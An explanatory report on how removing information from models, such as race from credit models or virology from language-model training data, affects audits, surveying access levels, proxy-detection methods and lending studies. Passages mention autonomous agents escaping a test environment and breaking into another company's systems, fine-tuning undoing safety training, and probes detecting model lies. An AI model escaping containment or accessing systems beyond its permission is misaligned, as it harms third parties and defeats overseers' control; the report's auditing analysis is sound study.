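# Withholding information from a model and its effect on auditing

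## What does an auditor need, and what can be withheld from a model?

An AI model uses patterns learned from examples, called its training data, to turn inputs into outputs, such as a loan application into a credit score or a question into an answer. Developers decide what goes into the training data and what the model receives when people use it, and they sometimes leave things out on purpose. A bank may leave race and sex out of a credit model to make its lending fairer. A company building a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, may remove texts about dangerous viruses from the training data so that nobody can use the model to make one.

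Someone then has to check whether the omission had the intended effect. An auditor is anyone, inside or outside the developer, who tests a model to find out what it does or can do. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes an audit as a structured evaluation of how well a model and the methods behind it meet particular requirements. Some auditors look for discrimination, others for dangerous abilities or harmful behaviour. Any of these tests may depend on the information that the developer removed.

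### A lender and a language model

A lender that wants to predict which applicants will repay might delete the race column from its data and train a model on income, debts, employment history and postal code. Race is a sensitive attribute, a personal characteristic that the decision should not depend on. A model trained without it is called attribute-blind, and the policy of removing such attributes is called fairness through unawareness. The Alan Turing Institute's short guide *Attribute Removal (Fairness Through Unawareness)* classes attribute removal as the most basic fairness intervention and lists credit scoring among its uses. It also warns that postal code, education and previous employment may correlate strongly with the deleted attribute, and that finding every such variable is practically impossible.

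A proxy is a permitted input, or a combination of inputs, that carries information about a sensitive attribute. In a racially segregated city, postal code is a proxy for race. Proxy use occurs if the model gives a district lower scores because of what the postal code reveals about race, but not if it does so because a large employer there has just closed. The two cases can look very similar from outside the model.

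In the biology case, a developer collects web pages and scientific papers and, before training, removes those that explain how to grow or modify dangerous viruses. This is called data filtering. The finished model then does badly on a virology test. The auditor wants to know whether it would still do badly if someone worked hard to get help from it. A latent capability is something a model can do, or can be brought to do with little effort, that ordinary testing does not show. Elicitation is the auditor's effort to bring out the model's full ability through better prompts, tools, or fine-tuning, which means training the model further on chosen examples.

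OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download, by fine-tuning it as an attacker might, for biological and chemical tasks and for cyberattacks. The company concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the level of ability it classes as "High". This is better evidence than a low score from the original model would have been, because anyone who downloads the model can attempt the same fine-tuning.

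### The uninformed model and the uninformed auditor

An auditor can have information that is withheld from the model. The lender can delete race from the model's inputs and keep it in a separate file that only the compliance team may open. The developer of the language model can filter out virology and give its evaluators a list of what it removed.

The terms of an inquiry can also limit what auditors find out, even when no gap in the model's knowledge does. This happened in 2026, after autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, report that the only external investigation consisted of three researchers working for six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed beforehand. The investigators could not query the main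 model involved.

People easily confuse withholding information from a model with withholding it from an auditor, because the first often causes the second. The same records usually serve both, so a lender that never asks applicants about race keeps that information from both its model and its auditors. A developer that discards documents early and keeps no record of them cannot later tell an evaluator what is missing. Much of an auditor's evidence also comes from the model's answers, so information the model lacks may be missing from the evidence too.

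### Three routes from one to the other

Many audits of decision models rely on a flip test, in which the auditor changes only the sensitive attribute in an input and checks whether the output changes. If *a* is the attribute, *u* is all the other inputs and *f* is the model, the test compares *f*(1, *u*) with *f*(0, *u*). An attribute-blind model computes only *f*(*u*), so flipping *a* makes a difference of exactly zero, whether the model is harmless or relies heavily on postal code.

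Other audits compare outcomes, and for these the trouble lies in the records. A common measure is the demographic parity gap, the difference between the model's average output for one group and for another:

|E[*f*(*x*) | *A* = 1] − E[*f*(*x*) | *A* = 0]|

Here *x* is the input and *A* is the group a person belongs to. The auditor needs to know *A* for this calculation, but the model does not need to be given it. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, then trained a second network to act as the auditor and estimate each classifier's gap from 4 to 100 queries. When the auditor's network was reasonably large, more queries cut its average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Access to the classifier's internals reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, because the gap is a difference between two averages of outputs and can be estimated from the outputs alone.

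In that experiment, every query was labeled with its group, and half came from each group. A lender that never recorded race has only the average approval rate for all applicants, and an auditor can't separate that average by race even with access to the model's weights. Labeling a few applicants doesn't help much either. With approval rates near one half, 50 applicants in each group give a standard error of about ten percentage points on the difference in approval rates, and reducing that to one point takes about 5,000 in each group.

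Withholding information from a language model tends to remove knowledge that a test relies on. In a capability test, the auditor asks the model questions and treats the score as a measure of how much the model could help someone. If the developer has filtered the training data, a low score has several possible explanations. The model may be unable to help and hard to improve. It may lack only material that a user could supply by fine-tuning it or pasting papers into the prompt. Or the filter may have missed enough that the model still has the ability, but the auditor's prompts failed to bring it out. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "false negative" for a dangerous capability that exists but goes undetected. An auditor who takes the low score at face value risks this error.

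Auditors can misread a model's silence in the same way. They often look for a refusal, a warning, or a telling remark in the model's written reasoning. If the model knows too little to recognise a request as harmful, none of these will appear, and the auditor may wrongly conclude that the request was harmless.

Whether withholding information from a model hinders an audit depends on what is withheld, which test the auditors planned to run, what records exist elsewhere, and what the auditors may do with the model. The lender's auditors cannot use a flip test, but they can compare outcomes using the compliance team's file. A filtered model's low score is much easier to interpret if the evaluator may fine-tune the model. Withholding information sometimes even helps an audit, for instance when it keeps a model from learning what a test looks like.

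### Levels of access

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that the strength of an audit depends on what the developer lets the auditor see. They borrowed the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from software testing and added "outside-the-box" for information about how a developer built and deployed a system. The table lists fine-tuning separately from their white-box category because it matters so much for filtered models.

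| What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do | Use when the developer withheld something from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only (black-box) | Ask questions, run test sets, try to get round safeguards | Observe behaviour, though a low score stays ambiguous |
| Some internals, such as the probabilities of possible answers (grey-box) | Estimate how likely an answer is without sampling it many times | Pick up tendencies too rare to appear in a few replies |
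| Weights and activations (white-box) | Search for failures efficiently, read properties from inside the model | Check whether the model has inferred what nobody told it |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples | Measure how cheaply a missing ability comes back |
| Training data and documentation (outside-the-box) | Trace problems to their source, design targeted tests | See what the developer removed and what slipped through |

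One argument against relying on outputs alone is that a language model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try. Testing a finite number of them can reveal failures but, without further assumptions, can't rule them out. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to the user. An auditor who fears that a chatbot treats conservatives and liberals differently could read thousands of conversations, find no difference, and still have missed the conversations where one appears. With access to activations, the numbers a model computes while producing its answer, the auditor can train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from them. If the probe can't tell whether the user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence that the model won't pander to either. It is not proof, since another probe might succeed, and Casper and colleagues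 accept that such methods are imperfect.

OpenAI had made the case for fine-tuning earlier, in the system card, or safety document, released with GPT-4. In a passage quoted in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, the company wrote that its outside evaluators, from the Alignment Research Center, would need to test the final version and do their own fine-tuning to judge its risky capabilities reliably. Casper and colleagues cite several later experiments that bore this out, in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training.

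Access to the training data gives auditors the most direct check on a filter. Auditors of widely used public datasets have found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material that earlier users had overlooked, which suggests that developers can miss a lot of harmful material in data they believe is clean. Charnock and colleagues describe levels of access that a developer might give evaluators. At the lowest level, evaluators learn which topics and sources the developer excluded. At a higher level, they get estimates of how much dual-use material (which has both harmless and dangerous uses) passed the filters. At the highest level, they see how the developer selected its data and can run controlled searches on it. The public gets far less. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave OpenAI a score of zero for transparency about how it acquires its data.

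Researchers define levels of access differently, which matters when reading audit reports. Casper and colleagues put training data outside the box, whereas *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts it as part of white-box access. Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box, while Casper and colleagues class it as white-box. An auditor with "white-box access" may therefore never have seen the training data, which is a serious gap when auditing a filtered model.

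Not every audit needs the deepest access. Goyal and colleagues also tried to catch a developer who answers a query with the model's response to some other input. Their detector did no better than guessing when it had only the model's yes-or-no predictions, however many queries it had, but did better when it could see inside the model. For lies told by four large language models, the layer nearest the output gave nearly all the benefit of seeing inside. Those detectors were almost perfect on the kind of lie they had trained on, but averaged only 0.67 on new kinds, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. What an auditor needs depends on the question, and an audit for unequal outcomes mostly needs labelled data.

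### What auditors got in 2026

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the start of 2026 most outside assessors still worked from public information and products that anyone could use. Developers that gave more access did so under individual contracts, and could influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that the external evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. Some assessors had deeper access. OpenAI, for example, gave biosafety and cybersecurity testers versions of its models with and without safety mitigations, so they could distinguish what a model couldn't do from what it refused to do.

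Querying alone cannot always establish the limit of a model's abilities. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks through an ordinary programming interface, but could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities because the tasks were too easy. With a filtered model, the danger is instead a score that is too low. In both cases, the score alone leaves the model's real limit unknown. Access also still depended largely on the developers' goodwill. In September, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that the UK's AI Security Institute would not get to test the two companies' new models.

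Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, to narrow the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. METR could share its main conclusions about risk with the public in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

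OpenAI followed in November with a program, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that brings in Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Critics found the access narrower than the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes one researcher complaining that assessors have very narrow scopes and no access to the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff beyond the pre-approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

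On paper, the programme covers nearly every row of the table. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's list of what assessors may receive, which includes model checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, training and evaluation data, and technical documentation. Access to each depends on what the evaluation needs. Apollo Research is to look for models that work against their developers, METR is to look for misbehaviour in a large training run, Transluce is to examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire is to study the models' internals. As announced, none of the four has the job of checking what a data filter removed or comparing outcomes between groups of people.

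## What happens to proxy use when a sensitive attribute is removed, and which tests still find it?

When a lender deletes race from its data, the remaining columns still contain whatever information about race they held before. A model trained on those columns will use that information wherever it improves predictions. For a simple model, an auditor can calculate how much of the deleted column's influence returns through the remaining columns, and the same calculation explains why some popular tests don't detect it.

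### Omitted-variable bias

Suppose a lender's records follow this equation:

Y = b_0 + b_R·R + b_Z·Z + e

Y is the recorded outcome, such as a measure of credit risk. R is the sensitive attribute, coded 1 for one group and 0 for the other. Z is a proxy, such as living in a certain district, and e is an error unrelated to R or Z. The coefficient b_R is the difference in outcome between the groups among people with the same Z, and b_Z is the effect of living in the district within each group. With enough data on Y, R and Z, a least-squares regression (the standard way to fit this kind of equation) recovers both coefficients.

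If the lender drops R and regresses Y on Z alone, the slope is the covariance of Y and Z, which measures how far they vary together, divided by the variance of Z. Substituting the equation for Y gives:

Cov(Y, Z) / Var(Z) = b_Z + b_R·Cov(R, Z) / Var(Z)

The constant b_0 drops out because it does not vary, and e drops out because it is uncorrelated with Z. This leaves the true coefficient on the proxy plus an extra term called omitted-variable bias. The extra term is zero only if the outcome does not depend on R once Z is known, or if Z is uncorrelated with R. Huang and Hooker (2026) point out in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* that proxy discrimination is a special case of this bias, in which the omitted variable is the protected characteristic. The new slope is still the best one for predicting Y from Z, but it is a biased estimate of what the district itself contributes.

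Suppose two groups are the same size, and Z = 1 for 80% of people in group 1 and 20% of people in group 0. Recorded risk is 10 + 6R, so it is 16 for everyone in group 1 and 10 for everyone in group 0, regardless of district. Half of all applicants have Z = 1, so Var(Z) is 0.25. 40% of applicants have both R = 1 and Z = 1, so Cov(R, Z) is 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15. The blind model's slope on Z is therefore 0 + 6 × 0.15 / 0.25 = 3.6, although the true coefficient is zero. Average risk is 13, so the model predicts 11.2 when Z = 0 and 14.8 when Z = 1.

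| Group | Z | Share of all applicants | Recorded risk | Blind model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40% | 16 | 14.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 16 | 11.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 10 | 14.8 |
| 0 | 0 | 40% | 10 | 11.2 |

The average prediction is 0.8 × 14.8 + 0.2 × 11.2 = 14.08 for group 1 and 11.92 for group 0, a gap of 2.16. A model given R would have predicted 16 and 10, a gap of 6, so deleting the column removed about two thirds of the gap. But because most people in the district belong to group 1, the model now overstates the risk of group 0 members who live there by 4.8 points, an error the model with R would not make.

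The surviving share of the gap, 36%, is the squared correlation between R and Z. In a linear model with many inputs, when risk depends on R alone, as it does here, the surviving share is the fraction of the variation in R that the inputs jointly explain. Adding a second proxy with the same 80/20 split, unrelated to the first within each group, would raise the gap from 2.16 to 3.18. Modern lenders use hundreds of inputs, and with enough of them a blind model can come close to the full gap of 6. Training with R and then neutralising it would remove the extra term, because the model would give the district itself a coefficient of zero.

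### What a flip test returns

A flip test changes R from 0 to 1 and measures how the score changes. In the model given R, the score rises by 6, which is exactly the gap between the groups. In the blind model the change is zero, as it would be for any model that doesn't use R as an input. This result is falsely reassuring, since the blind model still scores group 1 higher by 2.16 points on average, solely because of what the district reveals about R.

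If the auditor flipped Z instead, the prediction would change by 3.6, which would show that the model relies on the district but not why. Suppose a second lender's records follow the equation 11.2 + 3.6Z, in which R has no effect, perhaps because a large employer in the district has closed. A blind model trained on those records would predict 14.8 and 11.2, as before, with the same gap of 2.16 between the groups. Only the first lender's model engages in proxy use, even though the two models are identical. An auditor who has only the model and a list of applicants cannot tell the two cases apart, even if the list is labelled by group, and would also need recorded outcomes.

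Black, Yeom and Fredrikson (2019) also note in *FlipTest* that flipping an attribute misses correlated inputs, and is impossible when the model does not take the attribute. Their method instead pairs each member of one group with a similar member of the other, choosing the pairs to minimize the total difference between partners, and then compares the partners' outcomes. In the worked example, 40% of group 1 would have partners with the same Z. The other 60% live in the district and have partners who do not, so their scores are 3.6 points higher than their partners' scores. The average difference across all pairs is therefore 0.6 × 3.6 = 2.16, which is the whole gap.

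Pairing can also show who within a group is affected. Black and colleagues give a synthetic example of a hiring model that uses hair length and work experience. The women who were hired when their male counterparts were rejected tended to have much longer hair than the women who were rejected when their counterparts were hired. If these two groups of women are the same size, men and women are hired at equal rates, so an auditor who compares only those rates will miss the pattern. But the pairs depend on how the auditor measures similarity, and different outcomes within a pair don't prove discrimination. In the same example, the rejected women had much less work experience than their counterparts, and an employer might well be able to justify rejecting them for that reason.

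### Regressing decisions on all the inputs

Auditors often collect a lender's decisions, regress them on every available input plus race, and check whether race has a nonzero coefficient. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, call this a "kitchen sink" regression and describe it as the standard statistical test for disparate treatment. The test finds nothing when applied to a blind model. Every score in the worked example equals 11.2 + 3.6Z, so a regression of the scores on Z and R fits them perfectly with a coefficient of 3.6 on Z and 0 on R.

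The argument also holds for more complex models. In this regression, the coefficient on R measures differences between groups among people whose other inputs are identical. A blind model gives such people identical scores, so there are no differences to measure. If the model has curves or interactions that the regression cannot reproduce, R may get a non-zero coefficient, but this reflects the regression's poor fit, and a better-fitting regression would bring the coefficient back to zero.

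Jung and colleagues use the example of redlining, the historical practice of refusing mortgages to people in minority neighbourhoods. An auditor who controls for the borrower's neighbourhood will find no racial discrimination, because the lender discriminates by neighbourhood. Jung and colleagues call this error included-variable bias. The same error could have arisen in the 1971 case *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, in which an employer required a high-school diploma for promotion. The requirement excluded many Black workers and had little to do with the job. Controlling for diplomas would have shrunk the measured racial difference, because comparing only workers with the same diploma status hides the effect of the disputed rule.

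Leaving controls out creates the opposite problem, omitted-variable bias, this time in the audit rather than the model. If a lender looks at payment history and the auditor has no record of it, a legitimate difference between applicants can look like discrimination. Jung and colleagues try to avoid both errors by using all the data, including race, to estimate each person's risk, and then comparing groups at the same estimated risk. They also check how much an unrecorded factor could change the result. In 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York between 2008 and 2011, they found that officers searched Black and Hispanic people more often than white people with the same estimated risk of carrying a weapon. The differences were substantially larger than those from a regression that controlled for every available variable.

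This method tests for unequal treatment of equal risk, which is not quite the same as proxy use. It cannot be applied to the worked example, because no member of group 1 has the same recorded risk as any member of group 0. It also assumes that the recorded outcomes are sound. If past discrimination is why group 1's recorded risk is higher, adjusting for that risk will make the discrimination look justified.

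An auditor can also use omitted-variable bias as a test, by fitting one regression without R and another with it, then checking whether the coefficient on the suspected proxy changes. When the outcome is recorded risk, adding R lowers the coefficient on the district from 3.6 to 0 for the first lender but leaves it at 3.6 for the second. The test therefore distinguishes two cases that look the same from the model alone. Huang and Hooker credit the method to Pope and Sydnor (2011), and note that the US Federal Trade Commission used the same logic in 2007 to study whether credit-based insurance scores acted as a proxy for race in models of car-insurance claims.

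The comparison depends heavily on the choice of outcome. The Commission's study modelled the cost of claims, which no pricing formula determines. A draft rule from Colorado's insurance regulator applies the comparison to approvals and premiums. If a blind linear formula sets the premiums and the regression includes all of the formula's inputs, adding race cannot change the coefficients, just as in the kitchen-sink regression, so the insurer would pass whether or not its formula relied on proxies.

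Huang and Hooker also test prices, but with only a few controls. They used quotes from 34 Illinois car insurers for the same imaginary driver in 923 zip codes, and regressed the price on the state's figure for average claims cost and on whether the zip code was in Chicago. They then added an indicator for zip codes with a non-white majority and measured how much the coefficient on claims cost changed. With the usual formula for standard errors, none of the 34 changes was significant. That formula is for independent regressions, but these two use the same prices, so their estimates are correlated. Correcting for this cut the standard errors to about a twelfth, and all 34 changes became significant. Sixteen also exceeded 10%, the threshold Huang and Hooker had set for flagging a change.

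Those results are weaker evidence of proxy use than they appear, because with so few controls the minority indicator can pick up the effect of risk factors that insurers use but the regression omits. The industry had already objected that average claims cost is a poor substitute for each company's own measure of risk. Huang and Hooker present the exercise as an illustration of the method and draw no conclusions about individual insurers.

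### Searching inside the model

If the auditor can read the model itself, there is no need to infer proxy use from outputs. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, treat a model as a program and examine each part that computes an intermediate result. A part counts as proxy use if it is both associated with the sensitive attribute and influential on the final output. To measure influence, they replace the part's result for one person with its result for another person chosen at random, and record how often the decision changes. If P is the part's result, the association with R is

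1 − [H(P | R) + H(R | P)] / H(P, R)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The association is 0 when P and R are independent and 1 when each completely determines the other. The auditor sets a minimum for each measure, and the program flags any part that reaches both.

In the worked example, the auditor examines the step that checks whether Z equals 1. Its association with R is 0.16, and its influence is 0.5 because half of all random replacements change the score. Whether this counts as proxy use depends on the minimum association and influence the auditor has chosen.

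Requiring association in both directions avoids some false alarms. Zip codes may reveal race, but a bank that favours one mostly white and one mostly Black zip code is not using them as a proxy for race, because the step that picks out those two zip codes has no association with race. Requiring access to the program helps avoid a more serious error, which is missing real proxy use. Datta and colleagues describe a bank that uses zip codes to pick out white applicants for loans, then hides the pattern by also making offers to people who showed little interest in borrowing and would probably decline. Its offers no longer correlate with race, so comparing offer rates would not reveal the pattern. The search still finds the influential step in the program that sorts applicants by race.

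They also tried the method on the Adult dataset, census records of about 48,000 people that researchers often use to test fairness methods. They treated an income above $50,000 as an approved loan, deleted gender, and trained a decision tree, which sorts people through a series of yes-or-no questions. The tree's first question was about "relationship", a column whose values include "husband" and "wife". The search flagged this column as strongly associated with gender and influential on the decision.

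The method has several limits, most of which Datta and colleagues acknowledge. It needs the model's code or an equivalent description. It can miss a large number of weak proxies that matter only in combination, and deep neural networks are too large for it. Someone can evade it by rewriting the program so that no single step is a proxy. This weakness is hard to repair. Datta and colleagues prove that no definition based only on what a model computes, regardless of how its program is written, can meet four reasonable requirements at once. The method also can't distinguish between the two lenders described earlier, because their programs are identical. A person must still judge whether a flagged use is acceptable.

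For linear models, Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, deal with the problem of proxies spread over many inputs. If a model's prediction is β₁X₁ + … + βₙXₙ, they define a component as any sum

P = α₁β₁X₁ + … + αₙβₙXₙ

in which each α lies between 0 and 1. A component can therefore contain all of one input's contribution, part of another's and none of a third's. Its association with R is their squared correlation, and its influence is its variance divided by the variance of the model's predictions. The blind model in the worked example has one input, and the component 3.6Z has an association of 0.36 and an influence of 1. Yeom and colleagues advise against setting either threshold much above 0.05, so the auditor would flag this model easily.

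There are infinitely many components to check, so the auditor uses optimisation to find the most influential one whose association with R reaches the threshold. An approximate version of this search runs in under a second. It never misses a proxy that meets the definition, but it overestimates influence and so can raise false alarms. The auditor can check for these by calculating the component's true influence.

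One experiment used a model trained to predict violent crime rates in 1,994 American communities from 90 inputs, after the columns that directly measured race were removed. The sensitive attribute was the difference between the Black and white percentages of each community's population. The strongest single input had an association of 0.73 with this attribute. A component made from 58 inputs reached 0.85 and had about a third of the variance of the predictions. A reviewer who checked the inputs one at a time would have underestimated how well the model could track race.

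Yeom and colleagues found much weaker proxies in the Strategic Subject List, a model that Chicago police used to score people's risk of being involved in a shooting. No component with an association of 0.05 or more with race had an influence above 3%. But they had no access to the model, so they examined a linear imitation that reproduced about 80% of the variation in its scores, and they would have missed a proxy in the remaining 20%.

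### Altering the data and screening the inputs

An auditor who can run a model but not inspect its internals can test for proxy use by altering the data. In *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (2016), Adler, Falk and colleagues adjust each input until its distribution is the same in every group, changing as few values as possible. They then run the original model on the altered data. Any fall in accuracy measures how much the model relied on information about the attribute. The method requires no retraining and works even when the attribute is not one of the model's inputs.

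In the worked example, the adjustment would leave half of each group with Z = 1. This would change both Z and the score for 30% of applicants, and the gap between the groups would disappear. The auditor could report a consistency of 70%, the share of scores that stay the same. Adler and colleagues introduced consistency after accuracy gave almost arbitrary results on a set of 1,000 German credit records, where the models were poor to begin with.

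The method was checked on synthetic data in which three columns held the same information, one as a number, one as twice that number and one as its negative. A decision tree trained on the data used only the first column. Removing the information in any of the three reduced the tree's accuracy to about 50%, no better than guessing. An older test that measured only direct influence found none for the two unused columns. An attribute deleted from a lender's model is like those unused columns, because the model may still get the same information from other columns.

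The procedure adjusts inputs one at a time, so Adler and colleagues cannot guarantee that it removes all the information. For example, two yes-or-no inputs might each split evenly within both groups, while their answers match for everyone in group 1 and differ for everyone in group 0. Together they reveal everyone's group, but because each input already has the same distribution in both groups, the procedure changes nothing and the auditor measures no influence.

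Lenders often screen inputs for proxies before they train a model. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), based on 35 interviews with people involved in fair lending, found that firms vary widely in how they test for discrimination. Some keep green, yellow and red lists of variables, and one interviewee complained that regulators gave no concrete guidance on where to draw the lines.

*Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a uniform rule for these decisions. The rule flags an input if, in any region of its values, such as one zip code or one tenth of applicants ranked by income, the share of people who belong to a given group reaches a threshold T. Sharma works at Upstart, which runs an online lending marketplace. Upstart funded the research and has patent applications pending on some of the methods, so it has a commercial interest in their adoption.

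The threshold comes from Bayes' rule. Let π be the group's share of all applicants, so that the odds of belonging to it are π to 1 − π. Let B be the number of times more common a region is among members of the group than among everyone else. Within the region the odds are then Bπ to 1 − π, and the share of members is:

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

The lender chooses B, the strength of evidence it requires, and calculates a separate T for each group. If B is 19, T is 9.5 / (0.5 + 9.5) = 0.95 for a group that makes up half of all applicants, and 0.57 / (0.97 + 0.57) = 0.37 for a group that makes up 3%. Relative to each group's share of applicants, a zip code where 37% of residents belong to the smaller group is as revealing as one where 95% belong to the larger group. A fixed cut-off of 95% would protect minorities least, because it would require a B of about 614 to flag a proxy for the 3% group,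 but only 4.75 for a group that makes up 80% of applicants.

Sharma looks for the most revealing region because averages can hide it. In one simulation with 10,000 records, a fifth of the people belonged to the group, and their input values were concentrated in one narrow range. Group members made up 86% of the most revealing region, above the 83% threshold for B = 19, even though the correlation between the input and the group was only 0.02. On the Adult data, the rule also identified which values were revealing, such as "husband" as a proxy for being male.

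In the worked example, 80% of the people in the district belong to group 1, which corresponds to a B of 4. A lender that requires B = 19 would clear the input, and the model would keep its gap of 2.16. A lender that requires B = 3 would flag the input, because the threshold would then be 75%. Sharma suggests that lenders choose B partly by looking at inputs reviewers already accept, such as credit scores. This is practical, but the rule will then tend to approve any input that is no more revealing than those lenders use today.

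The rule is also applied to each input separately. Three inputs like Z, unrelated to one another within each group, would each pass at B = 19, but the odds that someone with all three belongs to group 1 would be 64 to 1, a probability of 98%. Sharma acknowledges this and recommends comparing outcomes between groups as well. Because the rule doesn't take the model into account, it can also flag an input to which the model gives no weight. It measures how well an input could serve as a proxy, while the methods of Datta, Yeom and Adler measure whether a particular model uses it as one.

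### Keeping the attribute for the auditor

All of these methods except the flip test require the auditor to have R, but none requires the lender to give R to the model.

| Method | Access to the model | Each person's group | Recorded outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip test | Run it on altered inputs | Not needed | Not needed |
| Matched pairs (Black and colleagues) | Run it | Needed | Not needed |
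| Comparison at equal risk (Jung and colleagues) | Decisions only | Needed | Needed |
| Shift in a proxy's coefficient, using recorded outcomes | None | Needed | Needed |
| Search of the program (Datta and colleagues) | Full description | Needed | Not needed |
| Search of a linear model (Yeom and colleagues) | Coefficients | Needed | Not needed |
| Altered data (Adler and colleagues) | Run it | Needed | Only to measure accuracy |
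| Screening of inputs (Sharma) | None | Needed | Not needed |

The flip test needs no information about anyone's real group because the auditor types in a value. For every other method, the auditor needs data that contain both Z and R to link them. A sample kept apart from the training data is enough. Datta and colleagues argue that it is acceptable for an auditor to hold or infer information that the model is forbidden to use, because the auditor uses it for a different purpose.

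Without such data, a search for proxies can find none for reasons unrelated to the model. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) proves a formal version of this for a method that explains decisions by combining a model with background knowledge, meaning known relationships between attributes. If the background knowledge does not mention the protected attribute, no input counts as a proxy under the method's definition, even a postal code that reveals race perfectly.

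If an auditor tries to predict R from the inputs and fails, that is only weak evidence that the inputs contain no information about R. As *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) explains, another predictor might detect a relationship that the first one missed. Without records of R, the auditor cannot even measure how well a predictor performs. Many lenders hold no such records, so their auditors use imputed attributes instead. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) warns that these can distort the regressions that regulators have proposed.

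## What have studies of attribute-blind lending and advertising found?

Lenders and advertising platforms have used attribute-blind models for years, and a few researchers have had enough data to measure how those models treat different groups. The results are mixed. In the largest lending study covered here, leaving out race and gender appears to have favoured Black borrowers and cost women money.

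### A fintech lender's loans

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examined 79,251 three-year personal loans made in 2019 through a large US online lending platform. The platform's software approved and priced every loan without human involvement and without using race or gender. The researchers had all the variables in the platform's risk model and each borrower's monthly repayments. They did not have borrowers' recorded race or gender, so they used the platform's estimates, which were based on names and, for race, addresses.

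Coots and colleagues used a test from the economist Gary Becker. If a lender prices each loan according to its true risk and wants the same expected return from everyone, loans to different groups should be equally profitable. If one group's loans earn more, the lender has probably charged that group too much for its risk. Coots and colleagues measured profit as an annualised internal rate of return, the yearly discount rate at which the repayments are worth the sum lent. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men returned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%.

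An auditor who compared only average interest rates would have reached a different conclusion. Black borrowers paid 20.2% on average and white borrowers 19.4%, while women paid 19.6% and men 19.7%, so the auditor would have suspected the platform of overcharging Black borrowers but not women. But 13.4% of Black borrowers defaulted, compared with 10.7% of white borrowers, and 10.5% of women defaulted, compared with 11.8% of men. Black borrowers' interest rates were therefore low relative to their risk, while women's were high.

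Default rates alone would not have shown whether the groups faced the same standard either. Suppose a lender judges everyone's risk of default perfectly and approves anyone below 10%. If most of the approved people in one group have a risk of 8%, and most in another have a risk of 3%, the first group will default more often even though both faced the same standard. Comparing profits avoids much of this problem, because the interest rate is supposed to make up for the risk.

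Coots and colleagues checked two other explanations for the gaps in profit. The first was that the platform, as lenders often do, wanted a higher return on riskier loans. Its target returns for Black and male borrowers were among the highest, so this should have made their loans more profitable. The second was that men and Black borrowers shopped around more and accepted only good offers. To test this, the researchers took 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023 and predicted the returns if every approved applicant had accepted the loan they first requested, and the gaps remained. This check is weaker than the first because it applies a formula fitted to 2019 borrowers to later applicants, most of whom turned down the platform's offers.

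The platform withheld its estimates of risk, so the researchers trained their own blind model on the same variables and checked its calibration, meaning whether, for example, about 10% of the people given a 10% risk defaulted. The model was well calibrated for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers and for men. It clearly underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated the risk of women. A rebuilt model may differ from the original, so the researchers also used the interest rate as a stand-in for the platform's score. Among people charged the same rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men, which suggests that the platform's model made the same errors.

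Omitted-variable bias produces this pattern, as in the earlier worked example, where the blind model underestimated the average risk of group 1. Coots and colleagues do not know what the platform's variables fail to capture, but they suggest that borrowers with similar finances may differ in how much help they can get from family and friends when money is short.

When they added race and gender to the model, it became well calibrated for every group. They estimate that if a lender used this model, approval rates would fall by about 3 percentage points for Black applicants and rise by 1.5 points for women. Average interest rates would rise by 0.8 points for Black borrowers and 0.3 points for men, and hardly change for anyone else. These estimates are only illustrative, because US law forbids lenders to use race or gender in this way.

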